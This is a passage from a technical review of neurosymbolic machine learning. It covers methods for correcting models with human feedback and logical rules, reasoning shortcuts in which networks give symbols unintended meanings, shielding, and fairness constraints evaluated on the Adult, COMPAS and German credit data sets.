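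Editing can raise or lower accuracy. If the guideline is right, editing by hand raised accuracy from 49.5 to 71.4 per cent, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant on this measure. If the original data are right, the same edits lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 59.8 per cent. Suggestions from the data recovered about half of that loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions are only a partial safeguard, because people may insist on a mistaken rule or accept suggestions uncritically. Participants accepted about 90 per cent of the suggested edits, and one decided to "just follow the AI" after it kept rejecting age as a factor in house prices.

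In a simulation on the heart disease data, Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining needed 148 labelled cases to match CoExplain. Labelling them would take about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. However, this task had only four input variables and trees small enough to read. To edit an image classifier this way, the user would first need reliable concept values to put in the tree.

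### Repairing the rules from data

Editing methods usually rely on the person's feedback being of high quality, according to Teso and colleagues. Theory revision instead starts with a set of rules that is probably flawed and looks for small changes that make it fit labelled examples better. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) extends this old technique with NeTheR, a program that can add small neural networks to the rules.

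In their example, the task is to find photographs of birds or fish taken by Alice or Bob, except that Alice's animals must not be able to fly. An expert writes

(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow bones ∨ gills)

This misses penguins, which don't have hollow bones, and leaves out the condition on Alice's animals. NeTheR can remove a condition, add one from the recorded data, or insert a "neural concept", a network that learns from the photographs to detect whatever property would improve the rule, such as wings. Additions joined by "or" make the rule cover more pictures, and those joined by "and" make it cover fewer.

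Training a network for every possible insertion would take too long, so NeTheR first estimates how much each insertion would help. It finds the examples whose classification the insertion could change, then calculates the best and worst results, in which the new network gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Bocklandt and colleagues illustrate this with ten photographs and the F1 score, which is 1 only if a rule finds every positive example and no others. The initial rule scores 0.55. Adding one neural concept could bring the score to anything between 0.50 and 0.86, while adding an ordinary condition would bring it to 0.77 for certain. Halfway between 0.50 and 0.86 is 0.68, so the ordinary condition is the better choice. If earlier neural concepts had achieved 80 per cent of their possible gain, the expected score would be 0.79 and NeTheR would try the neural concept.

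Bocklandt and colleagues generated 216 tasks from nine data sets by writing a correct formula for each task and removing parts of it. NeTheR improved the average F1 score on every data set, by 0.07 to 0.15, and had the best average rank of the methods they compared. On photographs of birds, it raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, while a neural network trained without the flawed formula scored only about 0.52.

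These tasks suited NeTheR because a few local changes could repair each formula. Another 171 tasks started from a decision tree learned from the data, and this tree could differ more from the correct formula. NeTheR still improved the score on all six image data sets, by 0.05 to 0.16, but lowered it on all three data sets of music and time series. In those three, the neural concepts looked useful on the data NeTheR used to choose between changes, but did not work on new examples.

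Theory revision is the only one of these methods designed to correct the person's mistakes. It assumes the labels are correct, so it is unsuitable when the person wants to overrule them. If the examples label quaggas as zebras, it treats a rule that quaggas are not zebras as an error to repair. The person can protect part of the formula from changes, but then has to know which part is right.

The invented concepts also make the model harder to understand, because nobody chose their meaning. The user would have to work out what each one detects, as with an unlabelled neuron. Bocklandt and colleagues accept this in exchange for greater expressive power.

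### Choosing between them

Giving feedback also affects how people see the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback on object detection were biased against the system. Other studies found that giving feedback increased trust, but their tasks were more subjective. Someone who keeps correcting obvious mistakes may underrate a model that is improving.

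Teso and colleagues' principles for correctable systems include that users should be able to reverse their changes easily and see the effects. An edited tree meets both principles well, because the user can compare the old and new versions. A stored example or rule is also easy to delete, if the system allows it. A penalty meets the principles less well, because it changes weights throughout the network.

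Penalising explanations, preferably at the level of concepts, is the most practical of the four methods for an existing large image classifier. Conversation suits tasks where new categories keep appearing and an expert is present. Editing is best for small tables of data with readable variables, and theory revision is best when the labels are more trustworthy than the rules.

| | Penalising explanations | Conversation | Editing a tree | Theory revision |
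|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person supplies | Marks on inputs or concepts that should not matter | Replies to the learner's reasons | A rewritten tree | A starting formula and labelled examples |
| What changes | The network's weights | Stored examples and rules | The network, rebuilt from the tree | The formula, with new networks inside it |
| Takes effect | After retraining | On the next picture | After a few minutes of editing | After about 22 minutes of computing |
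| Human effort | 50 or more marked examples, or one general instruction | A short exchange for each mistake | 9 to 14 edits | One formula, plus 1,000 to 17,000 labels in the tests |
| If the person is wrong | The network may lose useful evidence | The error takes effect at once | The model follows the error unless a suggestion corrects it | The labels overrule the person |
| Feedback in the tests | Simulated | Simulated | 28 real users; 15 others could only read the tree | None; a program generated the flawed rules |

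## Checking that the correction means what was intended

However a person gives a correction, it works as intended only if the network's concepts have the meanings the person intended. Rules alone often can't determine those meanings. Marra and colleagues describe a simple case in which a network looks at three pictures of handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every picture as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0, so training has nothing left to correct even though the network can't tell one digit from another.

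This is a reasoning shortcut, a way of satisfying the rules while giving the symbols meanings that nobody intended. More pictures would not help, because the network can read those as 0 too, but a little information from outside the rule would. If the pictures include every sum up to 9 and the network reads each digit separately, only the correct reading and the all-zeros reading fit. Reading 1 as some number k forces 2 to be read as 2k, 3 as 3k and so on up to 9k, which is a single digit only if k is 0 or 1. A single picture with the label "1" would therefore rule out the shortcut.

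### Pedestrians read as red lights

The standard example comes from driving. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), a system looks at pictures from a car's camera and decides whether to stop. It has to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light:

pedestrian(x) ∨ red_light(x) ↔ stop(x)

The training data give the right decision for each picture but don't label the pedestrians or the lights. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights will still always make the right decision, even if the data contain every combination of the two. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation will mention a red light that isn't there.

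The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network, with a new rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency if nobody is on the road. When it approaches a pedestrian, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the program lets the ambulance go, even though the rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. In the neurosymbolic cycle the user may change the rules in every round, so a shortcut that did no harm in one round can cause a wrong decision in the next.

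The names of the symbols make the problem easy to overlook. In an ordinary logic program, the rest of the program determines what a symbol means, and people assume that its name matches that meaning. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that this match isn't guaranteed in a network. There, red_light is just one of the outputs, and training can attach it to anything that satisfies the rules.

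### When the rules leave room for a shortcut

The underlying problem is one of identifiability. Concepts are identifiable if the intended reading of the pictures is the only one that fits the rules and the labels. To find out whether it is, Marconato and colleagues count the readings that fit. Let g be the true concept values in a picture, α(g) the values that the network reads instead, and β the function that applies the rules to concept values and returns a label. The number of shortcuts is

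Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping α that the network could learn. The bracket is 1 if the mapping always leads to the right label and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 leaves the intended mapping out of the count.

In the driving example, two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations. Three of them mean "stop", and the network can read each of these as any of the three without changing the label, which gives 3³ = 27 possible mappings. Only one combination means "go", so the network can read it in only one way. One of the 27 mappings is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, when the data cover every combination, a label that M combinations produce multiplies the number of possible mappings by Mᴹ.

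The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the data, the network and the training objective. With the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ instead of "c₁ or c₂", each combination has its own label and there are no shortcuts.

Each further combination in the data adds a condition that a mapping has to meet. Suppose a network reads digits separately and is trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 4 and 3 through the sums they share with 5, and 3 then fixes 2.

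The network's design determines which mappings it can learn. If one part of the driving network received only the people in a scene and another received only the traffic lights, neither could respond to the other's objects, and all 26 shortcuts would disappear. But someone would then have to outline the people and the lights in each picture, or use another network to find them, which would add that network's errors. An extra penalty in the training objective can also make some of the shortcuts score worse than the intended reading.

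If the count is zero, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts. According to the overview, this holds for probabilistic systems and for LTN with standard fuzzy operators, given unlimited data and pictures that fully determine their concepts. A program called countrss can estimate the count before anyone trains a network, if the network will read each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) checks whether the rules allow any reading besides the intended one. Testing only whether a swap of two concept values would go unnoticed isn't enough. In the opening example, the rule excludes every swap of two digits but still allows the all-zeros reading.

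### How often networks take shortcuts

Even when a shortcut fits the data, training may not find it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often it does by training three kinds of system until they had 30 networks of each kind that predicted the labels almost perfectly. The two tasks were to say whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s and to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination.

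| System | Odd or even: networks with a shortcut | Addition: networks with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| LTN | 100% | 100% |
| Any of the three, reading each bit or digit separately | 0% | 0% |

The encouraging result in the last row depends on the complete data. In a harder version of the addition task, the networks read digits separately and saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even and odd digits can then swap meanings without changing any of the sums. The numbers below are F1 scores on test pictures, out of 100.

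| Addition to the training | LTN: sums | LTN: digits | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 76.3 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 81.9 | 53.9 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Concept labels | 98.1 | 0.2 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 98.2 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| All three | 98.1 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

LTN without any additions is the most worrying case. It misidentifies nearly every digit but still gets nearly every sum right, so checking only the sums would not reveal the problem.

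"Reconstruction" means the network also has to redraw the picture from its concept values. This penalises reading two different digits as the same one, but a network that has swapped their meanings can still redraw both. "Entropy" is a reward for using all ten digit values about equally often, whether or not they are correct. Neither was reliable alone. Marconato and colleagues also supplied labels for some of the concepts, but these did not help LTN until the entropy reward was added. With the semantic loss, no combination raised the digit score above 61.5.

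Shortcuts also occur outside arithmetic. On real pictures from car cameras, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Errors in the labels were partly responsible, since annotators had wrongly marked many of the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent.

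### What reduces them

A second task that uses the same concepts can rule out interpretations of those concepts that fit the first task. Marconato and colleagues trained LTN on three pairs of digits. It scored 0 on the digits when it learned only their sums, 78.1 when it learned only their products, and 98.3 when it learned both.

The second task has to be well chosen. If the only data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, asking which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. Asking for the product also leaves one, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product. The overview is therefore wrong to state that the product removes every shortcut in this example. Asking both for the product and which digit is larger would remove them all.

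*Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gets the best recent result by using a handful of labels in a different way. It gives each concept a prototype, the average of the network's activations for a few labelled examples. The probability that a new picture shows the concept depends on the squared distance between the picture's activations and each prototype. If that distance is 1 for the "4" prototype, 4 for the "9" prototype, and much larger for the others, the probability of "4" is about e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = 0.95.

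With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 per cent on addition with the same even-and-odd restriction, and from 25 to 94 per cent on a logic task about simple shapes. Ordinary training adds the labels as a separate term in the loss, so they don't directly affect how the rules change the reading of an unlabelled picture. With prototypes, the labels do affect this directly. In one of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's examples, the rules classify animals as mammals, birds or fish, and the picture shows a dog. The correction is about 4,000 times stronger for "dog" than for "shark", while an ordinary network would correct both by roughly the same amount.

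This works only if pictures of the same concept produce similar activations, which is easier for a digit than for "obstacle on the road". Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on the driving pictures. But the overview lists four strategies that researchers have tried on those pictures, including prototypes and full concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into a single matrix and found that how a designer connects the rules to the network also plays a critical part in reducing shortcuts. This is compatible with the count being the same for all the systems above, because they allow the same all-or-nothing misreadings, but training may produce them more often in some systems than in others.

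Some shortcuts are easy to repair. If a network has consistently swapped 4 and 9, the user can rename the two outputs. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes an approach that treats two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by a relabelling that turns every solution into another solution. Renaming can't separate concepts the network has merged, for example when it reads every digit as 0.

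### Finding out which concepts are doubtful

When nobody can remove the shortcuts, it would help if the network at least had low confidence in the concepts they affect. But its confidence is normally high, for example when it classifies pedestrians as red lights.

A method called bears trains a group of networks and rewards them for solving the task with different concepts. Suppose five networks process an image of a pedestrian in front of a green light. Two predict a pedestrian, three predict a red light instead, and all five predict the green light. The average value is 0.4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "green light", so the user knows to distrust "pedestrian". According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

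A single network with a separate output for each concept usually can't express this kind of doubt. Suppose the label means that exactly one of two bits is 1, and the data don't determine which. The network should then give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. But two independent outputs of 0.5 give all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which contradict the label. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later values can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one network, and it matches or outperforms bears in how closely its confidence matches its accuracy and in how well it identifies concepts in unfamiliar data.

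Both methods are mainly useful for choosing which concepts a person should label, and neither removes a shortcut. In tests, choosing concepts this way took fewer labels than choosing those for which an ordinary network's predictions were uncertain.

### The reviewer's objection and the reply

A reviewer of the 2024 alignment paper for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence anticipated this problem. The reviewer supported the general approach but had one "big issue" with it, that people and networks can communicate through concepts only if the concepts have the same meaning for both. The reviewer named concept leakage and reasoning shortcuts as obstacles, and noted that shortcuts were known to affect LTN. The reviewer found them especially worrying when a person corrects a model, because the person's rule might not have the intended effect. This "could thwart attempts at communicating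 with users, and ultimately compromise alignment".

Wagner and Garcez replied by adding a paragraph in which they accept that shortcuts exist and propose to repair them by reasoning with the symbols. In their proposal, sound reasoning happens at the symbolic level, the truth values show how well the network's concepts agree with that reasoning, and a person in the loop brings the two into agreement. They expect this to make the model's interpretations match human ones as far as possible, "according to the satisfiability metric". In the letter to the reviewers, Wagner says more cautiously that the approach "may" reduce the risk. The added paragraph does not discuss leakage, and no experiment tests the claim about shortcuts.

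The satisfiability metric is the rules' truth value, which can be perfect even when the network has learned a shortcut. For a picture of a pedestrian, the correct reading is 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "red light", and the shortcut swaps these values. LTN's "or" gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 in both cases, so the driving rule is completely true either way. Marconato and colleagues prove in general that if a network's readings satisfy the rules with certainty, fuzzy logic gives the rules the highest possible truth value, whatever the symbols stand for.

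Reasoning with the symbols can't expose a shortcut either if it starts from the same rules, because a shortcut that satisfies every rule in the knowledge base also satisfies everything that follows logically from those rules.

A new rule can expose a shortcut if it does not follow from the old rules. Suppose the user adds that a scene never has both a red and a green light. If the data include pedestrians in front of green lights, a network that reads pedestrians as red lights breaks the new rule, and the rule's truth value drops. But other shortcuts may survive. With three concepts, six kinds of scene obey the new rule, and a network that looks at the whole scene can misread them in 5,183 ways without making a wrong decision. The new rule reduces this to 1,023. In one of the remaining ways, the network reads every scene in which the car must stop as a pedestrian with no lights. In other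 tasks, such as addition, the user has no new rule to supply because the existing rule is already complete.

The person in the loop is the stronger part of the reply, provided that the person looks at the pictures. Someone who sees that the network has predicted a red light where there is only a pedestrian has found the shortcut at once. They have supplied a concept label, which neither the rules nor the truth values contain. The reply would be convincing if the procedure required users to compare the predicted concepts with the pictures.

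Wagner and Garcez fit each concept probe to labelled pictures, which gives their method an advantage over the systems in these experiments, most of which had no concept labels. But retraining can undo this advantage. The network can satisfy the quagga rule by classifying the quagga as black and white, unless the user freezes the probes and the layers that feed them or keeps the labelled pictures in the training objective.

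### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

A constraint in the training loss only encourages the network to follow a rule, because the network can trade the rule off against other goals in the loss. Marra and colleagues contrast this with enforcement, in which a separate program checks each output while the system is in use and blocks or repairs any that break the rule. When the outputs are actions, this is called shielding. A shield can also operate during training, so that a robot learning by trial and error never carries out a forbidden action, whereas a penalty would discourage the action only after the robot had tried it.

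A short program could enforce the quagga rule by reading the three probes and, whenever they indicate an animal that is horse-like and striped but not black and white, removing "zebra" from the possible labels and returning the most likely one left. This needs no retraining, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and is easy to undo. The program would apply the rule every time, which training cannot guarantee, but it would do so even when the probes are wrong. A real zebra in poor light could then lose its label, because the rule would override any other evidence the network had used.

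Enforcement guarantees that the outputs agree with the rule as the program reads the symbols, but not that the symbols match the world. If a car's network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, a shield will stop the car for the other 999 and do nothing for that one. If the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance's shield will find no pedestrian and let the ambulance through. Marra and colleagues point out that a model can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user wanted.

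Enforcement also takes more computation. A training constraint can use a fast approximation of the rule, but a guarantee may require exact reasoning about every output, and for a robot that means reasoning many steps ahead. When this takes too long, designers can instead bound the probability of a violation or guarantee compliance only under stated conditions.

Enforcement is better for a rule that must never be broken, such as stopping for pedestrians. Training is better when the user wants the network to weigh the rule against other evidence. Both require someone to check the concepts.

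### Checks after a correction

The checks below start with the most direct. If one fails, the user should repair the concepts before going on to the next.

1. **Held-out concept labels.** Have people label the concepts in pictures that played no part in fitting the probes or in retraining, including plenty that meet the rule's condition. Tabulate the true concepts against the network's readings, because an average can hide a swap. Counting how many different values the network uses is not enough either. A network that uses only six of the ten digits has clearly merged some, but one that has swapped 4 and 9 still uses all ten. If labels are too expensive, train several networks separately and compare their concepts. Disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, though agreement does not rule them out.
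2. **Changed rules.** Write a rule under which the concepts have different consequences, as the ambulance's rule does for pedestrians and red lights. Work out the right answers by hand, then apply the rule to the network's concept values without any further training. A network with the right concepts should pass straight away.
3. **Unfamiliar inputs.** Test combinations that were missing from the training data, such as a pedestrian beside a green light or a brown striped animal that isn't a quagga. Even a network that reads every training picture correctly may misread a new combination of familiar concepts.
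4. **Freshly fitted probes.** Training on a probe's reading can change the reading without changing the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. Fit a new probe to the revised network, using labelled pictures that the old probe never saw, and compare the two. If the old probe now gives the quagga 0.9 for "black and white" and the new one gives it 0.1, retraining has satisfied the rule by distorting the old probe's reading. Then repeat the picture-editing test to see whether the label now changes as the rule requires.

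## A full case: correcting unfair predictions

Researchers have tested the method most on fairness, which avoids one of its main difficulties. A loan file records whether the applicant is a woman, so the user needs no concept probe for that predicate, and retraining cannot distort it. But writing a rule that means what the user intends is still harder than it looks.

### Two measures of unequal treatment

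Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. Researchers usually report the difference between the rates, which is 0.2 here and ideally 0. Disparate impact is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's rate. Here the ratio is 0.6, and ideally it would be 1. The 80 per cent rule, a common industry convention, treats a ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable.

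The two measures can give different impressions. If a model approves 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the difference is only 0.02, but the ratio is 0.33. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. In the first example the model refuses 50 men and 70 women, so comparing refusals gives 50/70, or 0.71, instead of the 0.6 for approvals.

Neither measure shows where a gap comes from. To find out, Wagner and Garcez used SHAP, which calculates how much the prediction changes, on average, when an input's value is added to different combinations of the other inputs. If women's average score is 0.20 lower than men's, SHAP might attribute 0.15 of the gap to reported income and 0.05 to late payments.

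### The simulated credit task

Wagner and Garcez began with invented loan applicants, 5,000 of each gender according to Wagner's thesis. Each has four hidden characteristics, such as income stability and spending restraint, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these gives the applicant's "customer quality", which determines the label and does not depend on gender. The network's only inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The simulation distorts these records by under-reporting women's errors, so any difference in how the network treats men and women comes from the records, not the labels.

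After 1,000 epochs of training on the labels alone, SHAP revealed a gap between the genders. Wagner and Garcez then sorted the women into five equal bands by customer quality, did the same for the men, and added a rule for each band:

∀x ∈ Fᵢ, y ∈ Mᵢ: D(x) ↔ D(y)

D(x) is the prediction that x will default, Fᵢ and Mᵢ are the women and men in band i, and ↔ means "if and only if". The rule therefore requires the same prediction for every woman and man in the same band. After retraining, what the paper calls "Disparity Impact" fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

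The 0.001 is almost certainly a difference between women and men in the model's output, for which the ideal is 0. The figure's caption describes values extracted with SHAP, and the text explains how to calculate a "parity difference" for each input from its SHAP values. If the number were disparate impact as the paper defines it, the result would be very unfair. With equal numbers of women and men, a ratio of 0.001 would mean that one group gets the counted prediction a thousand times as often as the other.

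On that reading, the rules removed nearly the whole gap. But the paper gives no accuracy for this task, and a network that predicted default for nobody would also have a difference of 0. The bands also relied on customer quality, which no real bank can observe. Wagner and Garcez acknowledge that such an ideal measure of similarity may not be feasible in practice.

### What the rule rewards

The formula compares individual women with individual men, and it is completely true only if everyone in the band gets the same prediction. Wagner and Garcez describe the rule slightly differently in the 2024 paper, writing that it makes both groups default equally on average if the program averages over people.

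Suppose a band contains 100 women and 100 men, and the network predicts default for 70 of the men. If it also predicts default for 70 of the women, the rates are equal, but only 58 per cent of the pairs agree (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it predicts default for all 100 women, 70 per cent of the pairs agree. The rule has a higher truth value in the second case, although the network treats the women worse.

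This matters most in the bands around the cut-off between "default" and "no default", where a small change in a person's score can decide the loan, and little in bands where nearly everyone gets the same prediction. The labels in the knowledge base also counteract it. Still, a user who wants equal rates should write a rule about the rates, and check the rates separately from the rule's truth value.

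### The three real data sets

The second experiment used three datasets that fairness researchers often use as benchmarks. Adult has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. German credit has 1,000 people, whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks. After cleaning, COMPAS has 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether each will reoffend. The protected attribute, which should not affect the outcome, was gender in the first two datasets and race in COMPAS.

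The network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, although Wagner's thesis gives 50 and 25. Wagner and Garcez used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the network on each part after training it on the other four. They first trained the network without fairness rules. They then ran it on the whole training set, ranked the members of each group by the network's outputs, and cut each ranking into five equal bands. The five rules were the same as before.

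Before retraining, the rules had truth values below 0.5, and Wagner and Garcez report a disparate impact of at most 0.4 and a parity difference of at least 0.03 on every data set. After retraining with the rules, the network met the thresholds for both measures on all three data sets.

Wagner and Garcez mainly compared their method with FNNC, a neural network published by Padala and Gujar in 2020, which adds fairness to the loss with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to optimise under constraints. They report an average gain in accuracy of 7.1 per cent over FNNC, even though Padala and Gujar used larger networks and tuned them extensively. Wagner and Garcez also compared their results with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, using ten-fold cross-validation. That comparison covers only accuracy, because the classifier's designers had not measured demographic parity or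 disparate impact.

The gain of 7.1 per cent does not show what the logical rules contributed. The two methods differ in their networks, tuning and way of enforcing fairness, and any of these differences could explain the gain. The experiment also skipped the step of the cycle in which an explanation method reveals the bias. Wagner and Garcez did not need this step, because the bias in these data sets is already well known.

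The starting values are also puzzling. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, calculated disparate impact directly from the data. They got 0.362 for Adult, 0.805 for COMPAS and 0.907 for German credit, so two of the three data sets pass the 80 per cent rule before any correction. Counting the opposite outcome does not explain the discrepancy, since it changes the COMPAS and German credit figures only to about 0.84 and 0.81. A network can widen a gap in its training data, but a drop from 0.907 to 0.4 would be remarkably large. Unless that happened, only Adult was a demanding test of the 80 per cent rule.

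### Equal ranks are not equal people

In the simulation, customer quality had the same distribution among women and men, so the top fifth of the women really did resemble the top fifth of the men. The real experiment has no such guarantee. Here are five women and five men, one for each band, with the network's estimated probability of a high income:

| Band | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
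| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network predicts a high income for one woman and three men. The rule pairs the woman at 0.3 with the man at 0.6 because both are in the middle of their group. If the two people in each pair must get the same prediction, both groups must have the same number of predicted high incomes. The rule therefore imposes demographic parity, whether or not the people it pairs are alike.

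Wagner and Garcez call the bands risk classes and describe them as the model's assessment of risk, but a woman and a man in the same class can have very different estimated risks, as the scores of the two people in band 3 of the table show. All the correction comes from ranking the groups separately. Pairing people with the same score would have changed nothing, because they would already get the same prediction.

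Whether ranking by group is right depends on why the scores differ. If the network underestimates every woman by a similar amount, the rule corrects the error. If the groups really differ in the outcome, the rule equalises the rates by making some predictions less accurate. It doesn't correct mistakes within a group in either case. For example, if the network underrates women who work part-time, their scores put them in too low a band, and the rule matches them with the wrong men.

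The design does have the practical advantage that the bank does not have to ask new applicants their gender. It needs this information only for training, because the network does not use the rules once it is trained.

### One rule for the whole group

Greco and colleagues replaced the five bands with a single rule, which says that "everyone in the privileged group gets the positive prediction" holds exactly as far as the same statement about the unprivileged group:

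∀x (Priv(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unpriv(x) → C(x))

This rule compares groups instead of pairs, so it is closer to demographic parity. Taken literally, though, it counts everyone outside the group in question as a success, because the statement is vacuously true for them. If a model approves half of 200 men and half of 100 women, the statement about men has a truth value of 200/300, or 0.67, and the one about women 250/300, or 0.83, even though the approval rates are equal. Since the results below do approach parity, the software presumably averages over each group separately. When reusing the rule, it would be better to write it that way, with guarded quantifiers.

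| Data set | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with it | Disparate impact in the data | Disparate impact with the rule | Parity difference with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.362 | 0.949 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.805 | 0.957 | 0.020 |
| German credit | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.907 | 0.966 | 0.021 |

Greco and colleagues present the fourth column as the result for the network without the rule, but its figures match those for the raw data to three decimal places, so they probably describe the labels.

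The improvement on Adult is large. FNNC came even closer to equality there, but with lower accuracy. The result on the German data is much less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that about 65 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men there have good credit, so a model that predicted good credit for everyone would be right about 70 per cent of the time and perfectly fair by both measures.

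The rise in accuracy on all three data sets is also odd, because enforcing this kind of fairness normally lowers accuracy. The figures for Adult, for example, imply that 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women have a high income, so a model that predicted every income correctly would fail the 80 per cent rule. Greco and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained network overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of the training data, and that the rule counteracted this. If so, another remedy for overfitting might have raised accuracy just as much.

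### Would the answer change if the person did?

A model can approve different groups at equal rates and still treat particular people unfairly. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had their protected attribute been different. Checking this requires changing more than the gender recorded in a person's file, because gender may have affected other entries too. For a female law school applicant, one would also change her test score and grades to what they would have been if she were male.

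*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) used a generative model to produce such a counterpart for each person and added the rule that both get the same prediction. Another version applied the rule separately to subgroups such as Black women and white men. The table below gives unfairness as the average squared difference between a person's prediction and their counterpart's. If all predictions were a strict yes or no, a value of 0.160 would mean that 16 per cent of people got a different answer from their counterpart.

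| Model | Adult: unfairness | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: unfairness | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTN, labels only | 0.160 | 78.2% | 0.156 | 67.1% |
| LTN, one fairness rule | 0.065 | 75.8% | 0.047 | 67.5% |
| LTN, a rule for each subgroup | 0.055 | 81.2% | 0.045 | 65.1% |
| Ordinary network, counterparts added to the data | 0.074 | 82.5% | 0.072 | 66.1% |
| GAN-based rival | 0.216 | 77.7% | 0.107 | 68.5% |
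| DCEVAE, a rival based on an autoencoder | 0.109 | 83.1% | 0.188 | 66.5% |

The ordinary network is the most informative comparison because it had the same architecture and counterparts as the LTN versions. The LTN versions were fairer, modestly on Adult and more so on COMPAS, but usually lost some accuracy. The last two methods were at a disadvantage because Heilmann and colleagues tested them on counterparts from another source instead of the ones those methods generate.

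A correction that reduces unfairness on average can still increase it for a subgroup. With one general rule on the Adult dataset, white men benefited most, while unfairness increased for women in the "other" ethnic category. The subgroup rules mostly prevented this.

Heilmann and colleagues also gave explanations a more active role than SHAP had in 2021. Their program looks for features, such as age, that a person cannot change but that would often have reversed an unfavourable prediction had they been different. If this happens much more often in one group, the program writes a rule against it. On COMPAS it found that age mattered disproportionately for Black defendants. Adding a rule that age should make no difference for them cut unfairness from 0.047 to 0.032, but accuracy fell from 67.5 to 64.5 per cent, and the imbalance grew for other features, especially the number of prior offences.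 In one run on Adult, the program added three such rules in turn, and unfairness in the worst-affected subgroup rose from 0.073 to 0.139. An automatic cycle of explanation and correction can therefore shift a problem from one feature or group to another.

These results all depend on the counterparts being realistic. The generative model learns them from the data and from a diagram of which features influence which. The researchers take this diagram from earlier work. If it wrongly leaves out an effect of race on recorded offences, a defendant's counterpart keeps the same record, and the rule preserves a difference it should remove.

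### Does the logic make the difference?

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, ran the control experiment that the 2021 work lacked. They trained one network to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, then fine-tuned it in two ways. The first used an LTN formula to encourage the prediction to stay the same when a person's recorded race changes. The second encouraged this with an ordinary penalty in the loss, without logic.

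| Model | Accuracy | Parity difference | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Fine-tuned with logic | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Fine-tuned without logic | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

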